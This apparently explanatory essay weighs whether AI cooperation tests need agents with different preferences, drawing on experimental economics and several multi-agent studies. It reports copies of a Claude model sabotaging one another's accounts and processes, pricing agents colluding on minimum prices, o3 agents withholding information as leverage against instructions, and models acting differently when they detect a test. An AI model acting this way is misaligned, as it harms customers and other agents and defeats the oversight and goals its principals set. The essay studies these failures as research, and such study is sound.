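# Do tests of cooperation between AI agents need agents with different preferences?

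## What a cooperation test measures, and what "identical preferences" can mean

A cooperation test places two or more AI agents in a situation where they can do better together than apart, and measures how much of that improvement they achieve. In recent tests the agents are mostly large language models that get written instructions and can act in ways such as sending messages or making offers. Researchers run these tests to compare models and to find out what may happen when agents that work for different people meet in markets, negotiations and shared software projects.

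Many of the tests give every agent the same goal or the same rule for earning points. Critics object that people trade because they value things differently, so a test in which all agents value things alike removes the gains from trade and cannot show real cooperation. Defenders answer that agents with matching preferences still face hard problems of coordination and trust. The two sides do not always mean the same thing by "the same preferences", as a small example shows.

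Suppose an experimenter asks two agents, A and B, to divide six red chips and six blue chips in a limited time. If they share one score, with a point for each chip that either of them picks up, it makes no difference to either agent who holds which chip. They lose points only by reaching for the same chip or leaving some behind. If each agent instead gets a point for each chip in its own pile, A's instructions still match B's word for word, but every chip that A takes is one that B cannot have.

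### Environment, institution and behaviour

*Economics in the Laboratory* (Vernon Smith, 2007) divides every laboratory experiment into an environment, an institution and the resulting behaviour, a standard division in experimental economics. The environment consists of the agents' preferences, their endowments (what each agent holds before any exchange) and their costs, which depend on the technology available to them. The institution is the set of rules for who may send which messages and how messages turn into outcomes such as binding contracts. Behaviour is what the participants do, given the environment and the institution.

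In the chip example, the scoring rule and the starting piles belong to the environment. The rules on whether A and B may talk and whether an accepted offer binds them belong to the institution. Smith's Nobel lecture, *Constructivist and Ecological Rationality in Economics* (2002), describes the environment as the agent values that define the gains from trade, which are the improvements for all parties that an exchange makes possible. On this account, the possible gains exist before anyone makes an offer, and the institution and the agents' behaviour determine how much of them the agents collect.

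An AI benchmark keeps the environment and the institution fixed and changes only the model that plays the agents. If one model scores higher than another, the difference comes from the agents, apart from chance. A single model's score is harder to interpret. If agents in a market collect 90% of the possible gains, most of that may be due to the market's rules, since even zero-intelligence traders (programs that bid or ask at random) do well under some rules.

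The same division separates two ways of increasing cooperation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* presents CoopEval, a project that changes the rules of an interaction and leaves the agents' preferences over outcomes alone. An operator who tells every agent to care about the group's total changes the environment instead, if the instruction works. Experimenters who study people can create a preference by paying for outcomes (an induced value) instead of relying on the preferences subjects bring with them (home-grown preferences). Whether a written instruction does the same for a language model is disputed.

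### Shared goals, parallel self-interest and different tastes

"The agents have identical values" can describe two different environments. Under a shared goal, every agent ranks outcomes the same way, for example because the experimenter scores each of them on the group's total. Under parallel self-interest, every agent has the same payoff rule but counts only its own results. Let x be a complete outcome, and let x_A and x_B be what A and B receive in it. A shared goal means that u_A(x) and u_B(x) put all outcomes in the same order. Parallel self-interest means that u_A(x) = f(x_A) and u_B(x) = f(x_B) for the same function f.

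*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, explicitly distinguishes symmetric objectives from identical preferences over outcomes. Two agents that both want a prize only one can win have symmetric objectives, while two members of a team that wins or loses together have identical preferences over outcomes. If A and B each want $10 for themselves, we would ordinarily say they want the same thing, but A ranks "A gets the $10" highest and B ranks it lowest, so their preferences over outcomes differ even if their tastes are the same.

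The prisoner's dilemma shows why the meaning of "identical preferences" matters. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. With typical payoffs, both get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets 0. Defecting earns an agent more points whatever the other does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), yet both do better if both cooperate. Economists call a situation with this structure a social dilemma. If each agent's score is instead the sum of both payoffs, mutual cooperation yields 6, a lone defection 5 and mutual defection 2. Cooperating is then best for each agent whatever the other does, so the dilemma disappears, even though the payoff table is unchanged. A researcher who reports only that "both agents had the same objective" could mean either case, so readers can't tell whether the agents faced a dilemma.

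Agents have different tastes when they put different relative values on the same goods or outcomes for themselves. In the chip example, say A starts with the six blue chips and B with the six red ones. If every chip is worth one point to its holder, each agent has 6 points, and no exchange can help both because the total stays at 12. If a red chip is instead worth two points to A and one to B, and a blue chip one point to A and two to B, each still starts with 6 points, but swapping all their chips gives each 12. The swap helps both because their relative values differ, so doubling all of B's points would not change the case for it. Agents with the same tastes can also gain from specialising or from evening out unequal endowments.

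Much of the technical literature uses a single scale from selfish to cooperative, which does not capture taste. In *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026) define an agent's payoff as α times its private payoff plus (1 − α) times a payoff shared by the whole team. If α = 0 for every agent, they have a shared goal. If α = 1, each agent counts only its private payoff, but α does not show whether the private payoffs all follow the same rule. For example, α = 1 in both versions of the chip exchange, the one with nothing to gain and the one that doubles both scores.

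### Identical models are not identical preferences

Tests often run copies of one model in every role, but a single line in each copy's instructions can be enough to give them conflicting goals. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite the same server software in a different programming language, without knowing at first about the other two. The copies soon treated one another as saboteurs, disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that killed competing processes in a loop. Over 120 episodes per model, 98% of the runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not settle.

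Market experiments assign values in a similar way. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), the buyers in an auction receive the same prompt template, filled in with the item's value to each buyer, and the prompt defines the buyer's payoff as that value minus the price. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) uses one model at a time to play all eleven buyers and eleven sellers in a market, each with a private limit price between $0.75 and $3.25. The market is a double auction, in which buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and a trade happens when a bid and an ask cross.

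Training can instead push agents towards a shared goal. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes language-model agents that learn from one collective reward, with no separate credit for individual contributions, and that have to learn their own roles and hierarchy. Anthropic likewise gave 45 agents an identical prompt to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, and the agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. So agents with a shared goal can do different things. They can also behave almost identically. In an early version of another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents picked the same name for their branch of the code. Neither the specialisation nor the matching names are enough to establish what the agents' preferences were.

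### Classes of test and kinds of failure

The usual classification of tests goes by how far the agents' interests agree. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, set out three classes:

- **Pure common interest:** whatever raises one agent's payoff raises the others' too. An example is Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and score as a team.
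- **Mixed motives:** interests partly agree and partly clash, as in alliance politics.
- **Pure conflicting interest:** one agent's gain is always another's loss, as in chess.

Pure conflict leaves no room for cooperation, but it is rare. Dafoe and colleagues cite a catalogue of all games with two players and two choices each. There are 144 such games if they are distinguished only by how the players rank the four outcomes, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest.

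A shared goal always produces a test of pure common interest. Parallel self-interest can produce any of the three classes, depending on which outcomes are possible. Two drivers who each care only about their own safety in effect share a goal when they choose which side of the road to drive on. Self-interested players in the prisoner's dilemma have mixed motives, and two claimants to one indivisible prize are in pure conflict. Different tastes usually produce mixed motives. For example, a buyer and a seller may both want the sale but disagree about the price. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes such a test, in which players receive coloured chips, value them privately and negotiate trades for their own benefit.

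Hammond and colleagues use a related scheme to sort failures. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal. Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals partly differ, and Hammond and colleagues apply the word to any outcome that falls short of the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where no agent can do better without another doing worse. Collusion is cooperation that outsiders have reason not to want, such as price-fixing. "The same goal" here means a shared goal in the strict sense, so mutual defection in a prisoner's dilemma counts as conflict even though both players have the same payoff rule.

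Each failure has occurred in experiments or in the field. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated miscoordination by training one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. The two sets of rules call for yielding to emergency vehicles on opposite sides. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The models are old, and Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to fade as agents get better at communicating. They don't expect conflict to fade in the same way, and greater capability may make it worse. Their example of conflict is GovSim, a 2024 benchmark in which agents draw on a common resource such as a fishing lake. Even the best of 15 models sustained the resource in only 54% of cases.

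Collusion doesn't require different preferences either. Anthropic put three to eight profit-maximising agents with identical wholesale costs into a pricing game and gave them a private channel. By the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. Without the channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny. The sellers cooperated well at their customers' expense, so any judgement of the result depends on whose gains the test measures.

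### Surplus, efficiency and validity

In a market, surplus measures the combined gain of the buyer and the seller. Suppose a buyer values an item at 10 and a seller can supply it at a cost of 4. The surplus from the sale is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, which is 6. Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, defines the buyer's profit as value minus price and the seller's as price minus cost. At a price of 7 each side gains 3, and at a price of 9 the buyer gains 1 and the seller 5. The price determines how the two sides split the surplus but doesn't change its size, and any price between 4 and 10 leaves both better off than no sale.

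The surplus in a market is the buyer's value minus the seller's value, added up over all sales. Allocative efficiency is that surplus as a share of the largest surplus possible. Suppose a seller values an item at 4, one buyer values it at 10 and another values it at 7. Selling to the first buyer produces a surplus of 6, while selling to the second produces 3, for an efficiency of 50%. In the market that Struski and colleagues built, the largest possible surplus is $7.50, so agents that realised $6.00 would reach 80%. Efficiency falls when agents miss worthwhile trades or when goods go to buyers who value them less, but it doesn't measure fairness.

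Whether such a number measures cooperation is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity.

Cooperation tests have validity problems. A team of agents may finish a task because it has plenty of computing power, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) warns that success alone does not show that the agents coordinated. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* notes that if agents are poor at pursuing their assigned goals, apparent cooperation may have no strategic meaning.

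Researchers also disagree about what counts as cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues define a cooperation problem as any situation in which agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so, which includes situations where a team shares a goal. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) directs the field towards social dilemmas and treats games of pure common interest as an easy case that avoids the harder problems. Dividing the chips for a shared score is therefore an undemanding test of cooperation under the broader definition, but a test only of coordination under the narrower one.

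## The case that agents must want different things

Researchers who dismiss games of pure common interest as too easy usually accept tests in which each agent looks after itself, even if all the agents have the same payoff rule. A stricter argument rejects those tests too, unless the agents also value things differently. It has four steps:

1. Cooperation means finding and realising mutual gains, which are outcomes that leave every party better off than it would be on its own.
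2. Mutual gains arise only because the parties value things differently.
3. A test in which all agents have identical values therefore contains no mutual gains to find.
4. So a high score in such a test shows something other than cooperation, such as skill at the task or obedience to instructions.

In the chip exchange, two agents with the same preferences had nothing to gain from a swap, so scoring them for agreeing to one would measure only their willingness to agree. When preferences differ, a swap can benefit both agents, and a pair that doesn't make it has missed that gain.

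Steps 3 and 4 follow from the first two, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject step 1 or step 2. The argument depends most on the word "only" in step 2. If different valuations are one source of gain and there are others, such as skills or endowments, agents with identical values may still have something to offer one another, and the argument fails. Whether there are other sources is a question for economic theory that benchmark scores can't settle.

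Step 1 resembles Dafoe and colleagues' definition but adds that the agents must find the gains themselves. This addition matters for social dilemmas, such as the four in which *CoopEval* compares ways to sustain cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with the same payoff rule both seem to gain from mutual cooperation. A defender of the argument can reply that the agents don't have to find this gain, because the experimenter has printed it in the payoff table. But then trust no longer counts as part of cooperation, which many researchers would not accept.

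The argument is more convincing against tests in which agents lose nothing by helping. *More Capable, Less Cooperative* describes an environment in which cooperation is "costless and trivially optimal" and agents are told to help one another. An agent that does well there may only have followed its instructions. But an agent that scores low because it withholds such help from a teammate has failed to cooperate by any definition.

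### What agents with identical values can skip

Agents with identical values can also skip some of the work that cooperation between strangers requires. If A knows that B values chips the same way A does, A can predict which offers B will accept by considering which ones A would accept.

This shortcut works best between copies of one model, and it depends on more than shared values. *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Johanson et al., 2022) discusses an earlier simulated economy, the AI Economist, whose workers had different skills but shared one set of learned parameters. Once two copies happened to make a trade, all the others could start looking for trades too. A test meant to rule out self-consultation may therefore have to vary the models as well as their preferences.

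Agents with identical values also don't have to learn what the other side wants. Johanson and colleagues treat an agent's taste as private information, so a partner has to infer it from offers and refusals. Outside the laboratory, an agent may not even know what its own side wants. According to the economics blog Knowledge Problem, people often can't specify their objectives in advance and learn them by seeing outcomes. If an experimenter writes each agent's values into its prompt, the agents don't have to discover what their own sides want, even if the values differ.

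Agents with a shared goal also don't need to agree on how to divide the gain. That problem remains for agents with parallel self-interest, which each want a larger share for themselves. This reason for requiring different preferences therefore counts against tests with shared goals, but not against every test with a common payoff rule.

Private values make the split harder to settle. Suppose a seller's cost is 4 and a buyer's value is 7. The seller may claim a cost of 8 to get a better price, and the buyer will then refuse a sale that would have been worth 3 to the two of them. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* cites a theorem by Myerson and Satterthwaite, which shows that when neither side knows the other's value, no voluntary scheme without an outside subsidy can in general give both sides a reason to be honest and also secure every worthwhile sale. The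 same paper calls bargaining "an ideal testbed" because it brings social norms, individual preferences and strategic reasoning into conflict.

Early learning agents did struggle with such negotiations. Johanson and colleagues recount a 2018 study in which Cao and colleagues had pairs of agents divide a set of items. The two agents valued the items differently, and neither could see the other's values. They learned to negotiate only when the researchers rewarded both for the sum of their scores. In 2021, Noukhovitch and colleagues got agents to negotiate without that change. Different tastes can also be an obstacle. If one neighbour wants to pay for a park and the other for a library, they may end up with neither, even if both are willing to cooperate.

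### Agents that bargain for different people

Much of the argument's appeal comes from a view of what AI agents will do for people, which Seb Krier sets out in detail in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. It starts from the economist Ronald Coase's idea that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict by a private deal if bargaining were cheap. Bargaining is usually expensive because somebody has to find everyone affected, negotiate with them and enforce the result, and these transaction costs can exceed the value of the deal. Krier expects personal AI agents to cut them drastically.

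Each agent would learn its owner's preferences in detail and bargain with other people's agents. It might learn, for example, that its owner tolerates loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays. In one of Krier's examples, a delivery truck's agent plans a route past the home of a child with asthma. The family's agent quotes a high price for diesel fumes, and the truck's agent compares it with the cost of another route. If the detour would cost $4 and the family would accept $3, the truck's agent can pay an amount in between and both sides gain. If the family wants $6, the truck takes the detour. Krier prefers this to a ban on emissions because a ban treats trivial and intolerable harms alike.

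The essay also covers how to divide the gain. A homeowner might demand an absurd price for letting a developer build nearby. Krier suggests a bargaining club, in which each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept and software combines the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. A homeowner who exaggerated would then risk the deal without raising their own payment, unless their entry set the price.

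Krier concedes that agents can't do everything. Someone first has to decide whether residents have a right to clean air or drivers have a right to pollute, and that decision affects who ends up richer. A poor farmer may sell pollution rights cheaply because they need cash. Courts have to enforce the deals, and bargaining doesn't protect against someone who intends to release a pathogen.

Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, similarly envisions agents as "faithful representatives" that negotiate for people. If that is how people will use agents, tests should include principals who want different things, because real principals do. This is a weaker conclusion than step 4. Krier's essay doesn't discuss cooperation benchmarks or claim that different preferences are the only source of mutual gain. Some of its examples depend on circumstances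 instead. In one, a neighbour in labour gets a clear road to the hospital, which anyone else on the street might want in her place. A paper that Krier co-wrote, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Séb Krier, continued* (2025), stresses "complementary skills and affordances" among agents, which are not differences in preference either.

### Doubts about the prisoner's dilemma

Cecilia Tilli of the Cooperative AI Foundation also thinks that high scores in familiar tests prove little, but on other grounds. In *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Tilli gives four reasons why more rounds of the prisoner's dilemma are unlikely to help:

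- The classic games are so simple that results may not carry over to real situations. In more complex games, researchers struggle to tell cooperativeness from general reasoning ability.
- Language models react strongly to how an experimenter words a game, and they have probably met the classic games in their training data.
- Current models are weak at pursuing goals, the validity problem mentioned earlier.
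- A model may recognise an artificial scenario as a test and behave differently because of it.

All of these problems remain when the agents have different preferences. An experimenter could give two models opposite preferences for chips and still get results that depend on the wording. Weak pursuit of goals may be an even bigger problem in this case, because the gains exist only if each agent acts on its assigned preference.

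Tilli proposes to study the properties of individual agents that predict how their interactions turn out. Researchers would first establish how a property affects outcomes. For example, agents in one experiment used a common resource more sustainably when they considered what would happen if everyone did the same. Researchers would then measure how strongly a given agent has the property. Tilli would still simulate whole scenarios to check the resulting predictions.

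Two items on Tilli's list matter for the argument about preferences: theory of mind, which includes the ability to model what other agents want, and whether an agent actively searches for Pareto improvements, changes that benefit someone and harm nobody. Theory of mind would be easier to measure if the agents had different preferences. When a partner's preferences match the agent's own, a correct prediction doesn't show whether the agent modelled the partner or just relied on its own preferences. Tilli doesn't draw this conclusion or call for tests with different preferences.

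The Cooperative AI Foundation's post on CoopEval gives a practical reason to expect agents with different goals. In an open system, nobody can assume that every participant has received the same moral instruction, or that an instruction to sacrifice one's own payoff will still hold under stronger optimisation. CoopEval therefore works on the rules rather than relying on moral instructions.

### Apples and bananas: an early test with different tastes

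Some years before the current language-model experiments, Johanson and colleagues at DeepMind built a test around agents with different tastes. The agents learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) and started with no knowledge of offers or trades. In *Fruit Market*, a simulated world of trees and water, ten players at a time gathered, exchanged and ate fruit. Half were apple farmers, who picked ripe apples at once but had only a 5% chance per time step of picking ripe bananas. They earned 1 point for eating an apple and 8 for eating a banana. The other half were banana farmers, for whom the two fruits were swapped.

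Players could offer up to three of one fruit for up to three of the other. When two nearby players had compatible offers, the software swapped the fruit in a single step, so neither could take the other's fruit without giving up their own. Even the most lopsided trade allowed benefited both sides. An apple farmer who gave three apples for one banana lost 3 points and gained 8.

The agents quickly learned to trade. At first they ate some of the fruit they were good at picking, but then they specialised in harvesting it and ate almost only what they got in exchange. When apple and banana trees were equally common, they settled on trading three apples for three bananas. When the researchers doubled the number of apple trees in a new run, the rate changed to three apples for two bananas, although the old rate would still have suited both sides.

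Prices followed supply across a wider range of runs. The price of apples rose when apple trees were scarce and fell when bananas were scarce. One map had walls between an apple-rich region, a banana-rich region and a middle region with few trees. Half of the agents in the middle became merchants, who bought fruit on one side and sold it on the other. They earned 22% to 32% more than neighbours with the same tastes and skills who sold only what they had picked.

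The agents responded less to changes in taste. When the researchers changed every agent's reward for apples, the price moved but production hardly did. Raising the reward only for banana farmers, the main buyers of apples, changed neither price nor production, and lowering it a lot reduced the price but not production. Johanson and colleagues had expected the banana farmers to outbid one another, and they called their supply and demand results overall "a partial success".

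Trade also proved fragile. Several changes suppressed it even though they left the farmers' skills and favourite fruit alone:

| Change | Effect on trade |
|---|---|
| No penalty for going hungry | Almost no exchanges |
| Each step costs 1 point instead of 0.25 | Very little trade, unless the map had a fixed marketplace |
| Players can only drop fruit or give it away | Agents soon stopped using these actions |
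| Only exactly matching offers lead to a swap | Little or no trade in 4 of 14 runs |
| Players build up an offer one fruit at a time | Trade emerged in only 4 of 14 runs |
| An older learning algorithm | No trade, and many agents never learned to feed themselves |

The hunger penalty gave agents a reason to carry spare fruit. Without it, apple farmers spent their time slowly picking bananas and ate them immediately, so they had nothing left to trade and could not discover trading. Large potential gains were not enough to make these agents cooperate. The strict argument is only that different values are necessary, so these failures don't contradict it. They are also weak evidence about today's language models, which have already been trained on text about prices and bargains.

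Johanson and colleagues come close to step 2 when they write that their agents can gain from trade "precisely because they have different tastes". This claim is about their particular world, where each extra apple is worth as much to a player as the last, so two players with the same tastes would have almost no reason to trade. The players also needed different skills, because an apple farmer who could pick bananas just as easily would have little need for a partner. Johanson and colleagues also describe how players with identical tastes could come to trade if each further piece of the same fruit were worth less and apples and bananas grew in separate places. They chose fixed roles instead because their agents learned to provide for themselves much more easily than to depend on one another.

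## The case that agents with identical preferences are enough

Agents with identical preferences can still need one another. One may hold information that another lacks, or both may lose out because neither trusts the other to do its part. In two experiments from 2026, language models that were told to pursue the same goal or given the same kind of payoff often missed most of the available gains.

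### Withholding help that costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative* simulates a company of ten agents, all copies of one model. Each agent starts with its own set of information, drawn from 100 pieces such as a department's budget or a region's market data. An agent always has two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. It has to request the pieces it lacks from other agents, wait for them to arrive and then submit the task, which earns $10,000. A public directory lists who holds what. Messages are free and unlimited, and a sender keeps its own copy of everything it sends.

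The prompt tells every agent to maximise "the system's overall revenue" and to cooperate. Each agent should therefore maximise W = R_1 + … + R_10, where R_i is the revenue from agent i's own tasks. Sending information raises W if it helps a colleague finish a task, but it doesn't change the sender's own R_i. So a selfish agent has no reason either to send information or to withhold it, while an agent that follows the instruction should always send it.

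The best policy is simple. Each agent requests everything it lacks, sends whatever a colleague requests, and submits each task as soon as it can. Since a task takes two rounds, ten agents with two tasks each at a time can finish about 200 in the 20 rounds of a run. A program that followed this policy averaged 204, which the researchers used as the optimum.

OpenAI's o3 finished 34 tasks, or 17% of the optimum, while the less capable o3-mini reached 50%. Across the eight models, scores barely correlated (r = 0.16) with general capability, as measured by users' ratings of chatbots, but eight models are too few to rule out a modest correlation.

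A low score could mean that agents withhold help or are bad at the job. To separate these two causes, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one condition, software requested every missing piece on the agents' behalf, and the agents decided what to send. In the other, software answered every request truthfully, and the agents only had to make requests and submit tasks. The scores below are percentages of the optimum.

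| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Sending automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

When sending was automated, o3 came close to the optimum, so it could do the rest of the job. Automating requests instead did not improve its performance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, shared information readily but was bad at asking for it.

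The agents' private notes support this reading of o3. Each agent wrote down its reasoning before each move, and the researchers searched these notes for phrases about withholding information or gaining leverage. They found such phrases in 39% of o3's notes and in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although it had been instructed to help the whole company.

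The evidence on o3-mini is less clear. Its score fell from 50% to 17% when software made the requests. But it had answered about 95% of requests when the agents made their own, and only 0.1% of its notes mentioned withholding or leverage. The extra requests may have overwhelmed it. Even o3 submitted only 43% of the tasks for which it had all the pieces when requests were automated, so a low score in that condition doesn't measure unwillingness alone.

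The researchers then tried three remedies:

- **An explicit protocol.** They added the best policy to the prompt as three short rules. GPT-5-mini's output doubled, and o3's rose by 83%.
- **A small bonus.** They paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared, a tenth of the value of a task. The output of o3 nearly tripled, from 34 tasks to 100, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, which already shared freely, gained 1%.
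- **Less information about colleagues.** The standard prompt showed a board with every agent's revenue, which may have made colleagues look like rivals. The researchers removed the board, the public messages and the agents' earlier notes. Five of the eight models improved by more than 20%, but Claude Sonnet 4's output fell by 15%.

The bonus gives even a selfish agent a reason to share, so o3's strong response suggests that it had been attending to its own revenue. A critic could object that the o3 agents never had a shared goal, only an instruction to adopt one. If so, the test measured whether a model adopts a goal from its prompt, which isn't quite the same as cooperation. The objection applies less easily to the models that shared readily and still fell short. With ten agents, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell a fifth short of the optimum. With twenty, it reached 73% of a new optimum of 400 tasks,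 Claude Sonnet 4 dropped to 51%, and DeepSeek-R1 finished no more tasks than it had with ten. Larger teams were harder to coordinate even though every agent had the same instructions.

All eight models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but the results show that a shared goal does not make cooperation automatic.

### A conflict between agents with the same payoff rule

Agents with parallel self-interest face a harder problem, because helping a partner can cost them something. The prisoner's dilemma from the first section has these payoffs, with A's points first:

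| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoff table stays the same if A and B swap places, so they have the same payoff rule. A point is also worth the same to both. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation raises each agent's payoff from 1 to 3, and this gain doesn't depend on any difference in preferences.

The gain comes from exchanging favours. When A cooperates, it gives up 1 or 2 points, depending on what B does, and raises B's payoff by 3 or 4. B can do the same for A. Each favour gives the recipient more than the giver loses, so both agents gain if they trade favours. But each would do even better by accepting the favour and not returning it.

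This contradicts step 2 of the strict argument, which says that mutual gains arise only from different valuations. The argument's defenders could restrict "mutual gains" to gains from swapping goods, but then they would be assuming much of what they want to prove. They could also repeat, correctly, that the experimenter has already found the gain and printed it in the table, but that doesn't help the agents much. In *CoopEval*, recent models defected almost every time even though the prompts spelled out the payoff rules for every player.

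### Four ways to secure the gain

*CoopEval* tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the older GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and matched the models in every combination, which produced more than 50,000 decisions. The models played four social dilemmas:

- **Prisoner's dilemma:** as above, but with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.
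- **Public goods game:** three players each decide whether to keep one point or pay it into a pot. The pot grows by half and all three share it equally. If everyone pays, each ends up with 1.5 points, but a player gets back only half a point for each point it puts in.
- **Traveller's dilemma:** two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Each has a reason to undercut the other until both charge 2.
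- **Trust game:** an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

The investor and the partner have different payoff rules, but in each of the other three games all the players have the same rule. The researchers rescaled the results so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. Without any help, the models averaged 0.072. GPT-4o was the only model that cooperated often, about half the time in most of the games.

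The researchers then added mechanisms that make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players. The payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 show how each one works.

With **repetition**, the same players meet again, and each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another, so they can expect to play five rounds in all. Suppose B cooperates until A defects and then defects forever. If A always cooperates, it can expect 3 × 5 = 15 points. If A defects from the start, it gets 5 points in the first round and can expect 1 × 4 = 4 more after that, for a total of 9.

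With **reputation**, each player gets a new partner every round, who can see how the player behaved in recent rounds. A fuller version also shows what happened in the rounds of the player's former partners, so the new partner can tell an unprovoked defection from a punishment.

Mediation lets players delegate their decisions to a third party whose plan is public. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, but defects for a player who delegates alone. If B delegates, A gets 3 points by delegating too and at most 1 by refusing.

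**Contracts** let players agree on transfers that depend on what they do. Suppose a lone defector has to give its partner 3 points. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 2 points instead of 5, which is less than the 3 points from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector yields 3 points instead of 0, which is more than the 1 point from defecting. Cooperating is therefore better whatever the partner does.

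For mediation and contracts, the models had to write the proposals themselves. Each player submitted one, all the players voted, and they then decided whether to use the winning proposal.

A theorem in *CoopEval* covers all four mechanisms. It applies when every player would prefer some other outcome to a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Each mechanism can then sustain the payoffs of the better outcome among selfish players, although repetition and the fuller form of reputation also require that further rounds be likely enough. In the proof, the players do their part in the better outcome and return to the equilibrium if anyone deviates. The proof doesn't require the players to have different preferences.

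The theorem shows only that cooperation is possible. Universal defection remains an equilibrium too, so the models still have to settle on the better one. The guarantee is also weaker for the histories of three rounds that the researchers used in practice, since players may then threaten punishments that they would have no reason to carry out. The scores varied widely:

| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
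|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.227 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, simpler version | 0.321 | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

The prisoner's dilemma alone gives the same ranking, so the unequal roles in the trust game don't explain the ranking. Emanuel Tewolde, who co-led the project, suggests in the Cooperative AI Foundation's post that models find some mechanisms easier to understand than others. A contract states the new incentives, whereas under a reputation system each agent has to interpret a history and guess what it predicts. Tewolde also warns that the ranking applies to these implementations. For example, the reputation systems gave agents no way to agree on what counts as good behaviour, and another design might do better.

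The last column of the table comes from a simulation of what would happen if users switched to the models that earned the most. All six models start with equal shares of a population. Over 1,000 steps, models that earn more gain share and those that earn less lose it. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o dies out because the others exploit it, and the little cooperation there was disappears. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection favours models that cooperate with one another, and the population gets almost all of the possible gain. The simulation only reweights the results of games already played, so no model learns anything. It suggests that cooperation under these mechanisms doesn't depend on naive agents, at least among these six models.

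The scores also differed a lot between models, as they should in a useful test. Under mediation, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning averaged 0.87, while GPT-4o averaged 0.24 because it often declined to delegate to the mediator that had won the vote.

*CoopEval* also included the stag hunt, a game in which players have no temptation to exploit a cooperative partner. Two players do best if both hunt a stag, but a player who hunts it alone fails, while hunting a hare is safe but earns less. Without a mechanism, the models averaged 3.7 points out of 5. Both reputation systems, which were the weakest mechanisms in the dilemmas, raised the average to at least 4.9. Models with the same payoff rule can therefore miss a gain just because they are unsure what the other will do, and a mechanism that reduces this uncertainty may not work when they are tempted to exploit each other.

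### Do copies cooperate because they are copies?

Another objection is that many of these tests pair a model with itself. An agent that knows its partner is a copy might reason that both will make the same choice, so cooperating would earn them 3 points each and defecting 1 point each. It would then cooperate without having to trust its partner or work out what the partner wants, and it might behave quite differently towards a stranger.

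Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. It is sound under evidential decision theory, because an agent's choice is evidence of what its copy will do, but not under causal decision theory, because the choice doesn't affect the copy.

Being copies doesn't guarantee cooperation, since the ten identical o3 agents reached 17% of the optimum. Agents' beliefs about their partners seem to matter more. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The researchers then told the models how similar the other agent's decision-making was to their own, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

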